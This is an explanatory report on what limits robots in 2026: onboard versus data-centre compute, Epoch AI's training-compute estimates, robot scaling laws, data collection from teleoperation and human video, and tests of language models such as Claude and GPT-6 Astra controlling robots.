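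Battery power limits the choice of chip. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, a humanoid's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours and the robot normally draws a few hundred watts. A Thor uses 40 to 130 watts, whereas a processor from Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the B300 and GB200, uses 1,200 to 1,400 watts and needs liquid cooling. Adding one of these processors to a robot that draws 300 watts would cut its running time from nearly seven hours to about an hour and a quarter, so Chiam and colleagues exaggerate when they write that it would drain the battery in minutes. Adding two, the number DreamZero uses, would cut the running time to about 40 minutes.

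Running the model in a data centre avoids the battery problem and lets several robots share a processor. A manufacturer that puts the chip in the robot has to buy one for every machine, including those that are idle. Chiam and colleagues estimate that sharing reduces the amount of advanced silicon needed per robot once more than about seven robots share a processor, and the amount of memory once more than about five do. DreamZero can serve at most seven robots per processor, so sharing would use about as much silicon as putting a chip in each robot. VLAs should benefit more from sharing because they process so few tokens that the processor spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and it can use the same fetch for several robots at once. DreamZero already keeps the processor busy with arithmetic, so each extra robot has to wait.

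Relying on a wireless connection also adds risks. Chiam and colleagues assumed a 10-millisecond round trip to a server near the robots, but a robot walking through a building may lose its signal while switching between wireless access points. Occasional long delays matter more than the average delay, since one late reply can stop the robot. The robot therefore needs a local controller that can keep it safe if the connection fails, and a balance network is small enough to run on board.

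Developers haven't settled on where to run their models. Figure runs Helix entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 on a separate H100. Chiam and colleagues expect large developers such as Nvidia and Google DeepMind to keep the heavy planning in data centres and leave a small model on the robot for fast control and safety. Companies whose robots do a narrow range of jobs can more easily run everything on the robot.

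### Two reasons for a small model

A network can be small because its task is easy or because the robot can't run a larger one fast enough. Balance controllers are small because the task is easy. SONIC's largest version runs with time to spare on the robot's own computer, but its smallest version already followed nearly all unfamiliar motions in simulation.

The reason is less clear for models that handle objects. Chiam and colleagues blame the hardware, while ameliakmichael argues that the vision-language models inside today's robots already identify objects and understand commands well enough, so larger ones wouldn't necessarily make the robots move better.

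Each explanation seems to fit some systems. π0.7 runs outside the robot, so the robot's battery doesn't limit its size, and its slowest calculation takes about half of the 240-millisecond delay it can tolerate. Its developers could probably have used a somewhat larger model if they had expected much benefit. Hardware seems to constrain DreamZero more, because larger video networks gave better movements and the 14-billion-parameter version already needs two data-centre processors.

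Simulation can separate the two explanations because a simulator can pause while a network calculates. If a much larger network handled objects better when given this extra time, slow hardware would be limiting robots. If it did no better, faster chips alone would not help, though the larger network might still improve with more training data.

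## Are robots short of training compute or of data?

Robots that handle objects are mainly short of data. In 2025 the largest models for controlling them had been trained with about a hundredth as much compute as the largest AI models of any kind, even though some companies were building both. The total was low partly because developers had too few recordings to make good use of a larger training run, so it doesn't show that a skilled robot will take little compute to train.

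### What Epoch AI counted

The figure of a hundredth comes from Epoch AI, which in 2025 compiled a list of robot models that their developers had tested on a real object-handling task. It could estimate the training compute of 26 of them.

Most of these models start from a network already trained on text or images. Epoch AI counted all of that earlier training, as long as the network's parameters affect what the robot does. For example, the estimate for RT-2, a VLA from Google DeepMind, includes the training of the vision-language model inside it and of two older networks inside that model.

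| Year | Model | Developer | Total training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM-SayCan | Google | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2023 | RT-2 | Google DeepMind | 5.7 × 10²³ |
| 2024 | π0 | Physical Intelligence | 6.1 × 10²² |
| 2025 | Helix | Figure | 8.8 × 10²² |
| 2025 | GR00T-N1.5 | Nvidia | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| 2025 | Grok 4 (a language model, for comparison) | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the training compute of the 14 robot models that ranked among the five largest of their time, and another to that of the largest AI models of all kinds. In August 2025 the robot line was at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the line for all AI was at about 2 × 10²⁶, about 100 times higher. Since 2018 the robot line had grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year and the other by about 5, so robotics was not catching up.

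The gap is a rough estimate. Epoch AI's margin of error for the robot line alone spans a factor of about 20. PaLM-SayCan raises the robot line because it used one of the largest language models of its day to choose the robot's next step. No later robot model on the list took as much compute. The gap is wider between two individual models from mid-2025: Grok 4 took nearly 900 times as much compute as GR00T-N1.5. Epoch AI left out many models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their compute even to within a factor of 30. It searched for larger robot training runs and found no convincing evidence of any.

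Much of the compute in these totals was used to train networks on text and images. Epoch AI separated out the compute used for robot training in ten of the models. The largest amount was about 10²³ FLOP, for GR00T-N1.5, which is over 100 times what the SONIC balance controller used but about 2,000 times less than the trend for the largest AI models.

### Why developers used so little

A small training run shows that a skill needs little compute only if the robot learns the skill, and the models on Epoch AI's list still struggled with generality and dexterity. Similarly, GPT-2 was trained with about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2019, less than a thousandth of the compute that fluent conversation turned out to need.

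Many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that also train far larger language models, so Epoch AI doubts that these laboratories lacked processors or the will to use them. It thinks they could not yet use more compute effectively, mainly because they had too little data and perhaps also because of hardware limits. This is an informed opinion based on correspondence with robotics experts and on public talks, not a measurement.

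If Epoch AI is right, robotics has a compute overhang, meaning that computing power already exists that developers can't use well until they have more data. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, a hundredfold increase would take about three years. A company that already trains huge language models could make the same increase in one step if it suddenly had enough good recordings, and its robots might then improve abruptly. A forecast has to allow for that possibility, although the overhang doesn't make the recordings any more likely to arrive.

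A worked example shows how quickly the data runs out. The robotics company Generalist AI trained a model called GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of recorded object handling, far more than anyone else had reported at the time. The company doesn't say how many tokens that makes, but at an assumed 100 tokens a second:

270,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 100 tokens ≈ 10¹¹ tokens

For a version of GEN-0 with 7 billion parameters, the usual rule gives the cost of one pass through the data:

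6 × 7 billion × 10¹¹ ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is only about twice the compute used to train GPT-2. To match the training compute of the largest AI models of 2025, the company would have to train on its recordings about 50,000 times, and a network learns less from each repetition. A model 100 times larger would still use only 4 × 10²³ FLOP per pass through the recordings.

The result depends on the assumed 100 tokens a second. π0 turns each view of the scene into 800 tokens, so ten views a second would produce 8,000 tokens a second, 80 times the assumed rate. But a kitchen looks much the same a tenth of a second later. Robot recordings are so repetitive that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Using more tokens for the same video therefore takes more compute without giving the network much more to learn.

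### How robots improve with scale

Researchers study the value of extra data or compute by training several versions of a model and fitting a curve called a scaling law. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers on robot models for experiments of this kind. For data, they fitted the curve:

error rate = (A / D)^α + E

D is the amount of data, and A and E are constants that differ from task to task. E is the error that remains however much data the model gets. The exponent α determines how fast the rest falls as data increases. If E is small, halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. The median α was 0.217, so the typical robot model needed about 24 times as much data to halve its error. By the same calculation, halving the error took 56 times as many parameters or 736 times as much compute.

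The evidence for the compute figure is much the weakest of the three. Only one of the 327 papers measured the effect of compute, and its largest run used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute used in GR00T-N1.5's robot training. Most of its experiments adapted an already trained model. Four involved pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and their median exponent implies that halving the error would take about 18 times as much compute.

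The median exponents for data imply that halving a robot's error takes about six times as much data on tasks like those in training, and about 460 times as much on unfamiliar tasks, which a general-purpose robot would have to handle. The second number is fragile, because it falls to about 20 without the experiments that the curve fits badly. Sartor and Thompson also say that robots improve faster with scale than language models do, but they compare robots' failure rates with language models' errors in predicting text, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other.

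Most of those experiments were small, but in November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported results from a much larger dataset. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving at predicting the next movement in a task they had not trained on. Error also fell smoothly as the data grew, and models with more pretraining succeeded more often in blind tests on real robots.

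Generalist AI takes the stalling as support for Moravec's paradox. Earlier researchers had seen language models stall at around 10 million parameters, so the company suggests that physical skill needs a much larger network. That would count against the idea that handling objects takes less computation than language. But the point at which a model stalls depends on the amount and variety of its data, and GEN-0 has to interpret camera images as well as move. The company also gives its compute only relative to its own largest run and doesn't publish the exponents of its curves, so outsiders can't check how it made the comparison.

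Graphs in the same announcement show the model still improving with more data, which suggests that it is still short of data, although the company says robotics is "no longer limited by data". It would be fairer to say that the company had found a way to collect data quickly, at more than 10,000 hours a week.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, compares the two shortages more directly. The developers trained a 5-billion-parameter VLA on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of a 20,000-hour dataset. With the two smaller amounts, its errors on new recordings fell at first and then rose, which suggests it had begun to memorise its training data. They also trained models of about 2.6, 5 and 10 billion parameters on the full dataset. The larger models did better, but size made less difference than data, and the developers concluded that data was the main bottleneck.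 This is compatible with GEN-0's results if a robot model needs a few billion parameters but, beyond that, mostly needs more recordings.

Training on text and images can make up for some of the missing robot data. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes robot policies built on vision-language models of up to 552 billion parameters. Larger models gave better results, and they helped most where robot data was scarce, conditions changed or the robot had to make precise contact. On a real robot, the 552-billion-parameter version plugged in a charger more reliably than one with 2 billion. A developer who is short of robot data may therefore still benefit from more compute.

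Recordings of driving are plentiful, and *Physical AI* includes a study of models trained on 500,000 hours of them. The models' predictions and simulated driving both improved steadily with compute, and the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. Driving is an imperfect guide to robotics because it involves no grasping, but these results suggest that robot developers would have a use for much more compute once they had the data.

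### GEN-0's successors

In April 2026, Generalist AI announced GEN-1, which it had trained on half a million hours of recordings. On a set of tasks that included folding boxes and packing phones, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data for each task. The company chose the tasks, and it says GEN-1 doesn't reach this level on all the tasks it has tried.

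More data alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. With Sartor and Thompson's median exponent, doubling the data would cut the error rate by about 14%, from 36% to 31%, but GEN-1's error rate was 1%. The company also changed its training methods, used more compute, and added reinforcement learning, which let the model learn from its own attempts. These changes may well have mattered more than the extra recordings.

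Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* followed in August 2026. GEN-1.5 can copy a task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on ten short, simple tasks such as opening a jar, and 83% of the time after ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task. By August, Generalist AI had been pretraining the model for over eight months, and had kept going because every measure it tracked was still improving.

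According to the GEN-0 announcement, the training system could process 6.85 years of recordings a day. At that rate, it would have processed about 14 million hours in those eight months, using most recordings many times. Assuming 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens per second of recording, the training would have taken roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is twice the largest robot-specific run Epoch AI found in 2025, but only about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest AI models that year. The estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low, because the company gives neither GEN-1.5's size nor its actual training speed.

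### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects general-purpose robots eventually but thinks they are missing an enormous amount of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings reported at the time totaled about one year. Collecting a ChatGPT-sized set at that rate would take 100,000 years.

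Collection has sped up a great deal since then. Generalist AI collects 10,000 hours of recordings a week, which is more than a year's worth, and Dyna Robotics has trained a model on a million hours, or 114 years. Measured by Dyna's total, the gap has shrunk to a factor of about 900. But both companies mostly record people, while Goldberg was counting video paired with a robot's own motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, finds that leading systems train on 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data. At 20,000 hours, the gap is still a factor of more than 40,000.

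The gap looks smaller in tokens than in hours, because a person reads only about five tokens a second. If a second of video is 100 tokens, a million hours of video contains 360 billion tokens, about a ninetieth of the 33 trillion used to train DeepSeek's largest model. But many of the video tokens repeat each other. Nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot needs, and it may need less than a chatbot if it can start with a chatbot's knowledge.

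### Recording robots and people

The data that fits a robot best comes from teleoperation. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes how a person uses controls to move the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and how the robot's joints move. The network then learns to predict what the person made the robot do next. Every hour of data requires a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. The largest public collection has only 3,500 hours, according to a 2026 survey of these methods in the newsletter Understanding AI.

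Collecting training data without a robot is cheaper. Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of data from people using handheld grippers with cameras, which record movements that a robot's gripper can copy. It then used about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data to adapt its model to real robots. Generalist AI says it pretrained GEN-0 and GEN-1 entirely on data from devices that people wore while working, although its original announcement of GEN-0 also mentioned data from robots.

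Ordinary video from a head-mounted camera is cheaper still. In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so it could film the cleaners and sell the footage to robotics companies. But video doesn't record forces or exact finger positions. Software has to estimate the hand's movements from the images, and Goldberg did not expect it to do so precisely in the foreseeable future.

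Imprecise data has still proved useful. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that a model's errors in predicting hand movements fell with almost perfect regularity as its training video grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and that real robots improved as those errors fell. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), robots succeeded 85.3% of the time when their models were pretrained on human video, compared with 61.3% when they were pretrained on the same amount of teleoperated robot data. The human videos showed a wider range of objects and homes, which may be the reason.

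Dyna Robotics took this approach furthest with its model Dyna-2. According to *ZEGO* (2026), increasing the human video from 1,000 to a million hours raised the average score on 14 real tasks from 20% to 53%, while the robot data used in the final stage of training stayed the same. Many news reports said the score rose from 20% to between 80% and 90%, but topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* points out that those numbers are for a single manufacturing task.

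A gain of 33 points is small for a thousandfold increase in data. Dyna Robotics is aiming for 10 million hours, which would raise the average to only 61% to 64% if the trend continued. More video of people will probably have to be combined with better methods or more robot data, as it was for GEN-1.

Companies can collect data from robots that are already doing paid work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 22 years of recordings from machines that have sorted over 100 million packages. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help. Goldberg wants companies to combine AI with conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, then use the robots' recordings to teach them related skills. Ambi has already used data from its sorting machines for package stacking. But sorting packages provides no data on handling laundry, and robots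 can't collect data in people's homes until they are useful enough for people to want them.

### Turning compute into data

Recording people and robots takes mostly labour and equipment, and needs only modest compute even when AI labels the recordings. Xiaomi, for example, used a 27-billion-parameter model to describe what happens in each segment of its 100,000 hours of recordings, which took about two weeks. By contrast, developers can make more simulation data and generated video by running more processors.

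Robots already get nearly all their walking practice in simulation, but simulation works less well for teaching them to use their hands. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot had to hammer a nail. The robot never learned when the program rewarded only complete success, because random movements almost never drive in a nail. With rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours but ended up with an awkward grip. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours and hammered better, so a small amount of human data greatly reduced the computation needed.

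The other obstacle is that simulators model physics inaccurately, especially friction and soft materials. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome these errors with variety, generating 5,704 hours of practice in 94,200 simulated settings. On a real robot, the resulting model could do simple tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers did not attempt tasks with cloth, rope or tight-fitting parts.

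A video model can learn how cloth and rope look when they move without anyone writing out the physics. *DreamDojo* (2026) presents a model trained on 44,000 hours of human video to predict the results of a robot's actions, so that a robot could practise inside the predictions. The model still depends on recordings, however, and a robot that practises on wrong predictions learns the wrong behaviour.

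Making training data this way can take far more compute than training the robot's own model. Nvidia used its Cosmos video models to make training data for GR00T-N1, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest of them took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 20 times its total for GR00T-N1. Epoch AI's totals leave out the compute used to make data, for both robot and language models, so its 100-fold gap doesn't reflect all the compute that some robot developers already use.

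Producing the video takes additional compute. DreamZero, the 14-billion-parameter world action model, originally needed about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to generate 1.6 seconds of video and movement, if each pass involves 2,500 tokens. Generating a million hours at that rate would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5. One pass of a 7-billion-parameter robot model through the same million hours would take only about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/300 as much. Faster video models would need less compute, but a company that relied mainly on generated video to close the data gap could still need as much as the developer of a large chatbot.

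## Can a language model control a robot itself?

The largest AI models were trained with far more compute than any robot model, so a company could try to get around the shortage of robot data by having one of them control the robot. This now works for tasks that can be done slowly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an evaluation company's index of robot-control tests, which ranks two general language models above every dedicated robot model. But these models pause for seconds between commands and are unreliable at many household tasks, and a humanoid they control still needs a faster system to keep it upright.

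### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

The idea of controlling a robot with a language model is older than ChatGPT. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces it to SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in April 2022. In SayCan, a language model split a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps like getting a rag and going to the spill, which other software carried out. In Code as Policies, another Google project first released in 2022, the model wrote a short program that called ready-made functions for recognising objects and moving the arm. Both systems used the language model for planning and relied on older robotics software to produce the movement.

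There are now four common ways to make the connection:

- The model commands the motors. It reads the sensors and writes out the next force, joint angle or hand movement as text, then does the same again.
- The model writes controller code. The program reads the sensors and drives the motors, and the model revises it between attempts.
- The model trains a policy. It designs the score, the network and the simulated practice, as engineers did for today's walking controllers.
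- The model steers a policy that already exists, for example by telling a walking controller to turn left or by correcting the movements a VLA proposes.

The robot has to keep waiting for the language model if the model commands the motors or checks a VLA's proposed movements before the robot carries them out. If the model has instead written a controller or trained a policy, or only tells a walking controller where to go, a program or a much smaller network can react while the language model is still calculating.

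### Anthropic's tests

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) compared all four methods in *Claude plays robotics*, a study Anthropic published in July. They tested twelve models, six from Anthropic's Claude series and the rest from OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba. The simulated robots were a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, an arm fixed in place in a kitchen, and a few simple toys, such as a pendulum to balance. The researchers also tried some of the models on a real Go2.

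The arm had to do tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and it replied with seven numbers that set the gripper's next movement. Each model made 200 attempts and succeeded in between 0 and 5.5% of them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, did best. Newer models got further before failing and were more likely to reach and grasp the right object.

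Many of the failures came from imprecise estimates of where objects were. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could move around the gripper camera's image to get the identity and distance of the object at any point. With it, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

Legged robots were harder to control. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced by commanding its motors but couldn't make it stand up. Several models wrote Python programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance.

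Even these results are best cases, because Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while each model calculated. They estimate that controlling the legs in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models produced one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. A humanoid's lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.3 seconds, so in 2.5 seconds it would grow more than 4,000-fold, and the robot would fall before the second command arrived. Without the pause, every model would have failed for that reason alone, and the test could not have measured the quality of its commands. A fixed arm can't fall over, so the researchers didn't pause the simulator when they tested the models on one.

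Closing this gap with faster chips would take a lot of computation. If each number takes three tokens, a command for 29 joints takes about 90, and 83 commands a second would take about 7,500 tokens a second. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to generate them, ten million times what HOVER uses to keep a humanoid upright.

Training a policy avoids the delay, since the language model finishes its work before the robot has to move. Berman and colleagues gave each model a graphics processor and four hours to train controllers for the legged robots. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 consistently trained the best ones, but no model trained a controller that could make the humanoid stand up. The setup was small. By default it simulated 32 robots at a time, compared with 4,096 in Rudin and colleagues' work, and the networks had at most 200,000 parameters. A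 human engineer might have failed under the same limits, so this result is weak evidence that language models can't train a humanoid controller.

The language models did much better when the four-legged robot had a ready-made walking controller and they only had to choose a speed and direction from the camera images. Mythos Preview scored highest on eleven navigation tasks, with 54 points out of 100. The models' main weakness was losing track of where the robot was, and a compass reading helped all of them. None could guide the real robot around a loop of office corridors. In one run, Opus 4.6 described a small bin as safely to one side when it was directly ahead, and the robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

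For the arm, the researchers used a VLA called MolmoAct, which proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. Every language model completed far more tasks this way than by controlling the arm directly, but still did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because the models overrode good proposals. They did better on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete by itself. Several language models managed some of these, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share, though each model made only 36 attempts.

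### Project Fetch

Anthropic's other robot experiment tested the programming a robot needs before it can do anything useful. For *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with little robotics experience tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Only four of them could use Claude. In *Project Fetch* (June 2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy described what happened when Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming alone, apart from a researcher who plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands.

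Both human teams had completed four of the programming tasks, including connecting to the robot's camera. The team without Claude took 361 minutes, and the team with Claude took 181. Opus 4.7 averaged under 10 minutes over three trials, about 19 times faster than the team with Claude, and wrote a tenth as much code.

Opus 4.7 got the robot into position behind the ball to knock it home, but controlled the ball too poorly to bring it back. People with a hand controller could do this after some practice, because they saw the ball go off course and adjusted the next push. Neither human team managed to write a program that fetched the ball, although a colleague with more robotics experience later succeeded. Ilie and colleagues also point out that none of the tasks involved low-level control, such as working out how to move the legs.

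### GPT-6 Astra

In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola (2026) argued in September that language models might soon be competent at operating robots in general. A model can already use a calculator or a web browser as a tool, and Isola thinks it could use a robot the same way. The model would run in the cloud and not be tuned to one kind of machine. A car or factory arm with an internet connection might then need only a software update that gave the model access to its sensors and motors. Robot skill could spread much faster this way than if engineers had to fit each type of robot with its own AI.

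Isola gives several caveats. The model's reasoning and the internet connection both delay commands. Established robot systems may be more reliable, which matters most where safety is at stake, and hackers might exploit the connection. Isola suspects that engineers can overcome the delays and unreliability, but wrote that robots controlled by language models still performed far worse than dedicated systems.

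OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra four days earlier, and tests of it soon suggested that the last point was out of date. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts with a real robot arm, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

A much larger set of tests shows a similar pattern. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra operated eight real robots without demonstrations or robot-specific training. It succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects. One arm folded cloth in 2 of 4 attempts, and three robots made a total of 11 attempts to insert a plug, all of which failed.

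Astra is much better at choosing where a hand should go than at working out how each joint should move. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that when they asked Astra for joint angles, it usually wrote a program to calculate them from the hand's target position. It produced the angles directly in only about 30% of cases, mostly for simple or repeated movements, and requiring it to do so lowered its success rate. It did best when it named the position the hand should reach and left the rest to standard robotics formulas. With a setup based on these findings, Astra completed 83.3% of 120 simulated tasks, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier system.

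Scores also rose sharply on the benchmark family that Berman and colleagues used. Their best model had completed 5.5% of the tasks by moving the arm directly. Three months later, the joint research team reported that Astra scored above 95% on harder versions of the benchmark. The comparison favors Astra because it was given demonstrations of the tasks beforehand and allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. On one of the harder versions, however, it scored above 97% within the usual step limit.

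### Minutes of calculation for seconds of movement

Astra is very slow even when it succeeds. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, the standard tasks allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, while Astra's calculations took an average of 55 minutes. On a real humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run calculating what to do next, and one attempt to pick up and drop an object took over an hour. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article on the Chinese robot industry's reaction, puts one calculation at 18.56 seconds. It mentions a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part, which is enough time for fewer than two commands at that speed.

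A pause for computation is harmless only if nothing else changes in the meantime. The joint research team also built a simulated apartment in which time kept running while Astra computed. Astra monitored a frying egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds later, and by then the egg had charred.

A common way to hide such delays is to start the next calculation while the arm is still moving. Wu and colleagues found that this didn't save time with Astra and lowered its success rate from 58% to 52%, a difference of only four attempts in 60. The success rate fell because Astra was poor at anticipating where the arm would be.

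Combining Astra with a VLA makes it more successful, though not necessarily cheaper. The joint research team paired it with π0.5, the successor to π0, on RoboDojo:

| Setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra sets goals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% |
| Astra alone | 15.6% |
| Astra checks π0.5's proposed movements, four at a time | 25.8% |
| Astra checks the movements and uses notes from demonstrations | 54.2% |

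In July, language models had made a VLA worse at tasks it could already do. By October, the two together did better than either alone, as long as the language model checked the VLA's work. Wu and colleagues also found that checking helped. When Astra could choose whether to hand a movement over to a VLA, it handed over too many, and its success rate fell from 90% to 58%. When it instead adjusted every movement the VLA proposed, the rate rose to 97%. But the best RoboDojo setup used about 19 million tokens per task, which would cost roughly $19 by the team's rule of thumb.

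### The November models

The robotics company XDOF tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the model succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

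Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated G1 humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts per task and was then tested on ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and Fable 5.2 scored 57.5. Astra played the right melody on a toy piano and fitted a part onto a moving cart every time. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation test. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The models act through code, so their success at walking the robot doesn't show that any of them could balance a humanoid one command at a time.

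Playground compares policies by their odds of outscoring π0, the best policy in its index in October 2024. The leader's odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026, and reached roughly 100 to 1 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Performance on precision tasks, which had not measurably improved in the year to August, also rose quickly. But on the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the top language model finishes only one in ten. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. A single attempt takes only about three minutes and costs about $12, so the model could become much cheaper to use by failing less often.

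It is not clear how much of this improvement comes from general ability. Ilie and colleagues write that Claude's earlier progress with robots came without any concerted effort to improve it. Playground found that, among 21 language models, those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 do far better with robots than their coding scores predict, and Playground believes that the developers trained them specifically to control robots. If so, skill with language explains only part of their results.

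### Where the fast control comes from

Training on language has not enabled these models to control a robot's movements quickly. 机器之心 reports that an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second lasted five seconds, because the model couldn't compute fast enough. On the real G1, Astra got the robot to turn and walk in all three attempts by sending speeds and directions to the manufacturer's own walking controller. The largest language models of 2025 took over a billion times as much compute to train as a network that makes a humanoid walk, but a model of that kind still needs the small network, or something like it, to keep the robot upright.

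That supports the claim that balance takes much less computation to run than language. It also makes the slowness of language models less of an obstacle than it seems, because a model can write, train or direct a fast controller instead of controlling the robot itself. The robot still has to wait, though, if a model checks each of a VLA's movements. Language models are already good at supervising walking controllers and, since Astra, at supervising VLAs. They can also write programs that balance a four-legged robot in simulation, but none of the models that Berman and colleagues tested in July could train a humanoid controller from scratch.

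OpenAI is betting that general models can control robots. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported in November that the company had moved its robotics researchers into its main research group. At the start of the year, the researchers had expected to build on video-generation models like Sora, but general models such as Astra turned out to work on robots directly. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, objects that high scores in simulation often don't carry over to real use, and that factories can't accept the delays and connection failures of a distant data centre.

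Researchers disagree about whether the small controllers will remain separate. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, thinks Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes. Williams adds that Astra is far too large to run on a robot, which would probably still need a small model as a backup.

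## What can robots do at the end of 2026, and what holds them back besides computation?

Robots now do paid work where the surroundings are predictable or where a small error does no harm, such as in warehouses and along undersea pipelines. They are much less dependable in homes. In September 2026 a humanoid finished 56% of the chores it attempted in 30 homes that were new to it. Faster chips might raise that rate, but they would not give a robot a good sense of touch or make it safe to stand next to.

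### What worked in February

In their February review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by how well the best robot could do each without human control.

| Grade | What robots had shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
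| Validated in the lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled conditions | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area | Carrying a person through a large building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work that pays for itself | Picking varied items in warehouses, inspecting things underwater |

All three navigation tasks reached one of the top two grades, but only one of the 11 object-handling tasks did. Navigation requires less precision, because a robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course but will miss a glass if its hand is off by that much. What a robot learns in simulation also transfers more reliably to the real world when it only has to move around.

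Warehouse picking is the exception because a company can arrange the warehouse to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows and retrieves goods, works in an area closed to people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such machines succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

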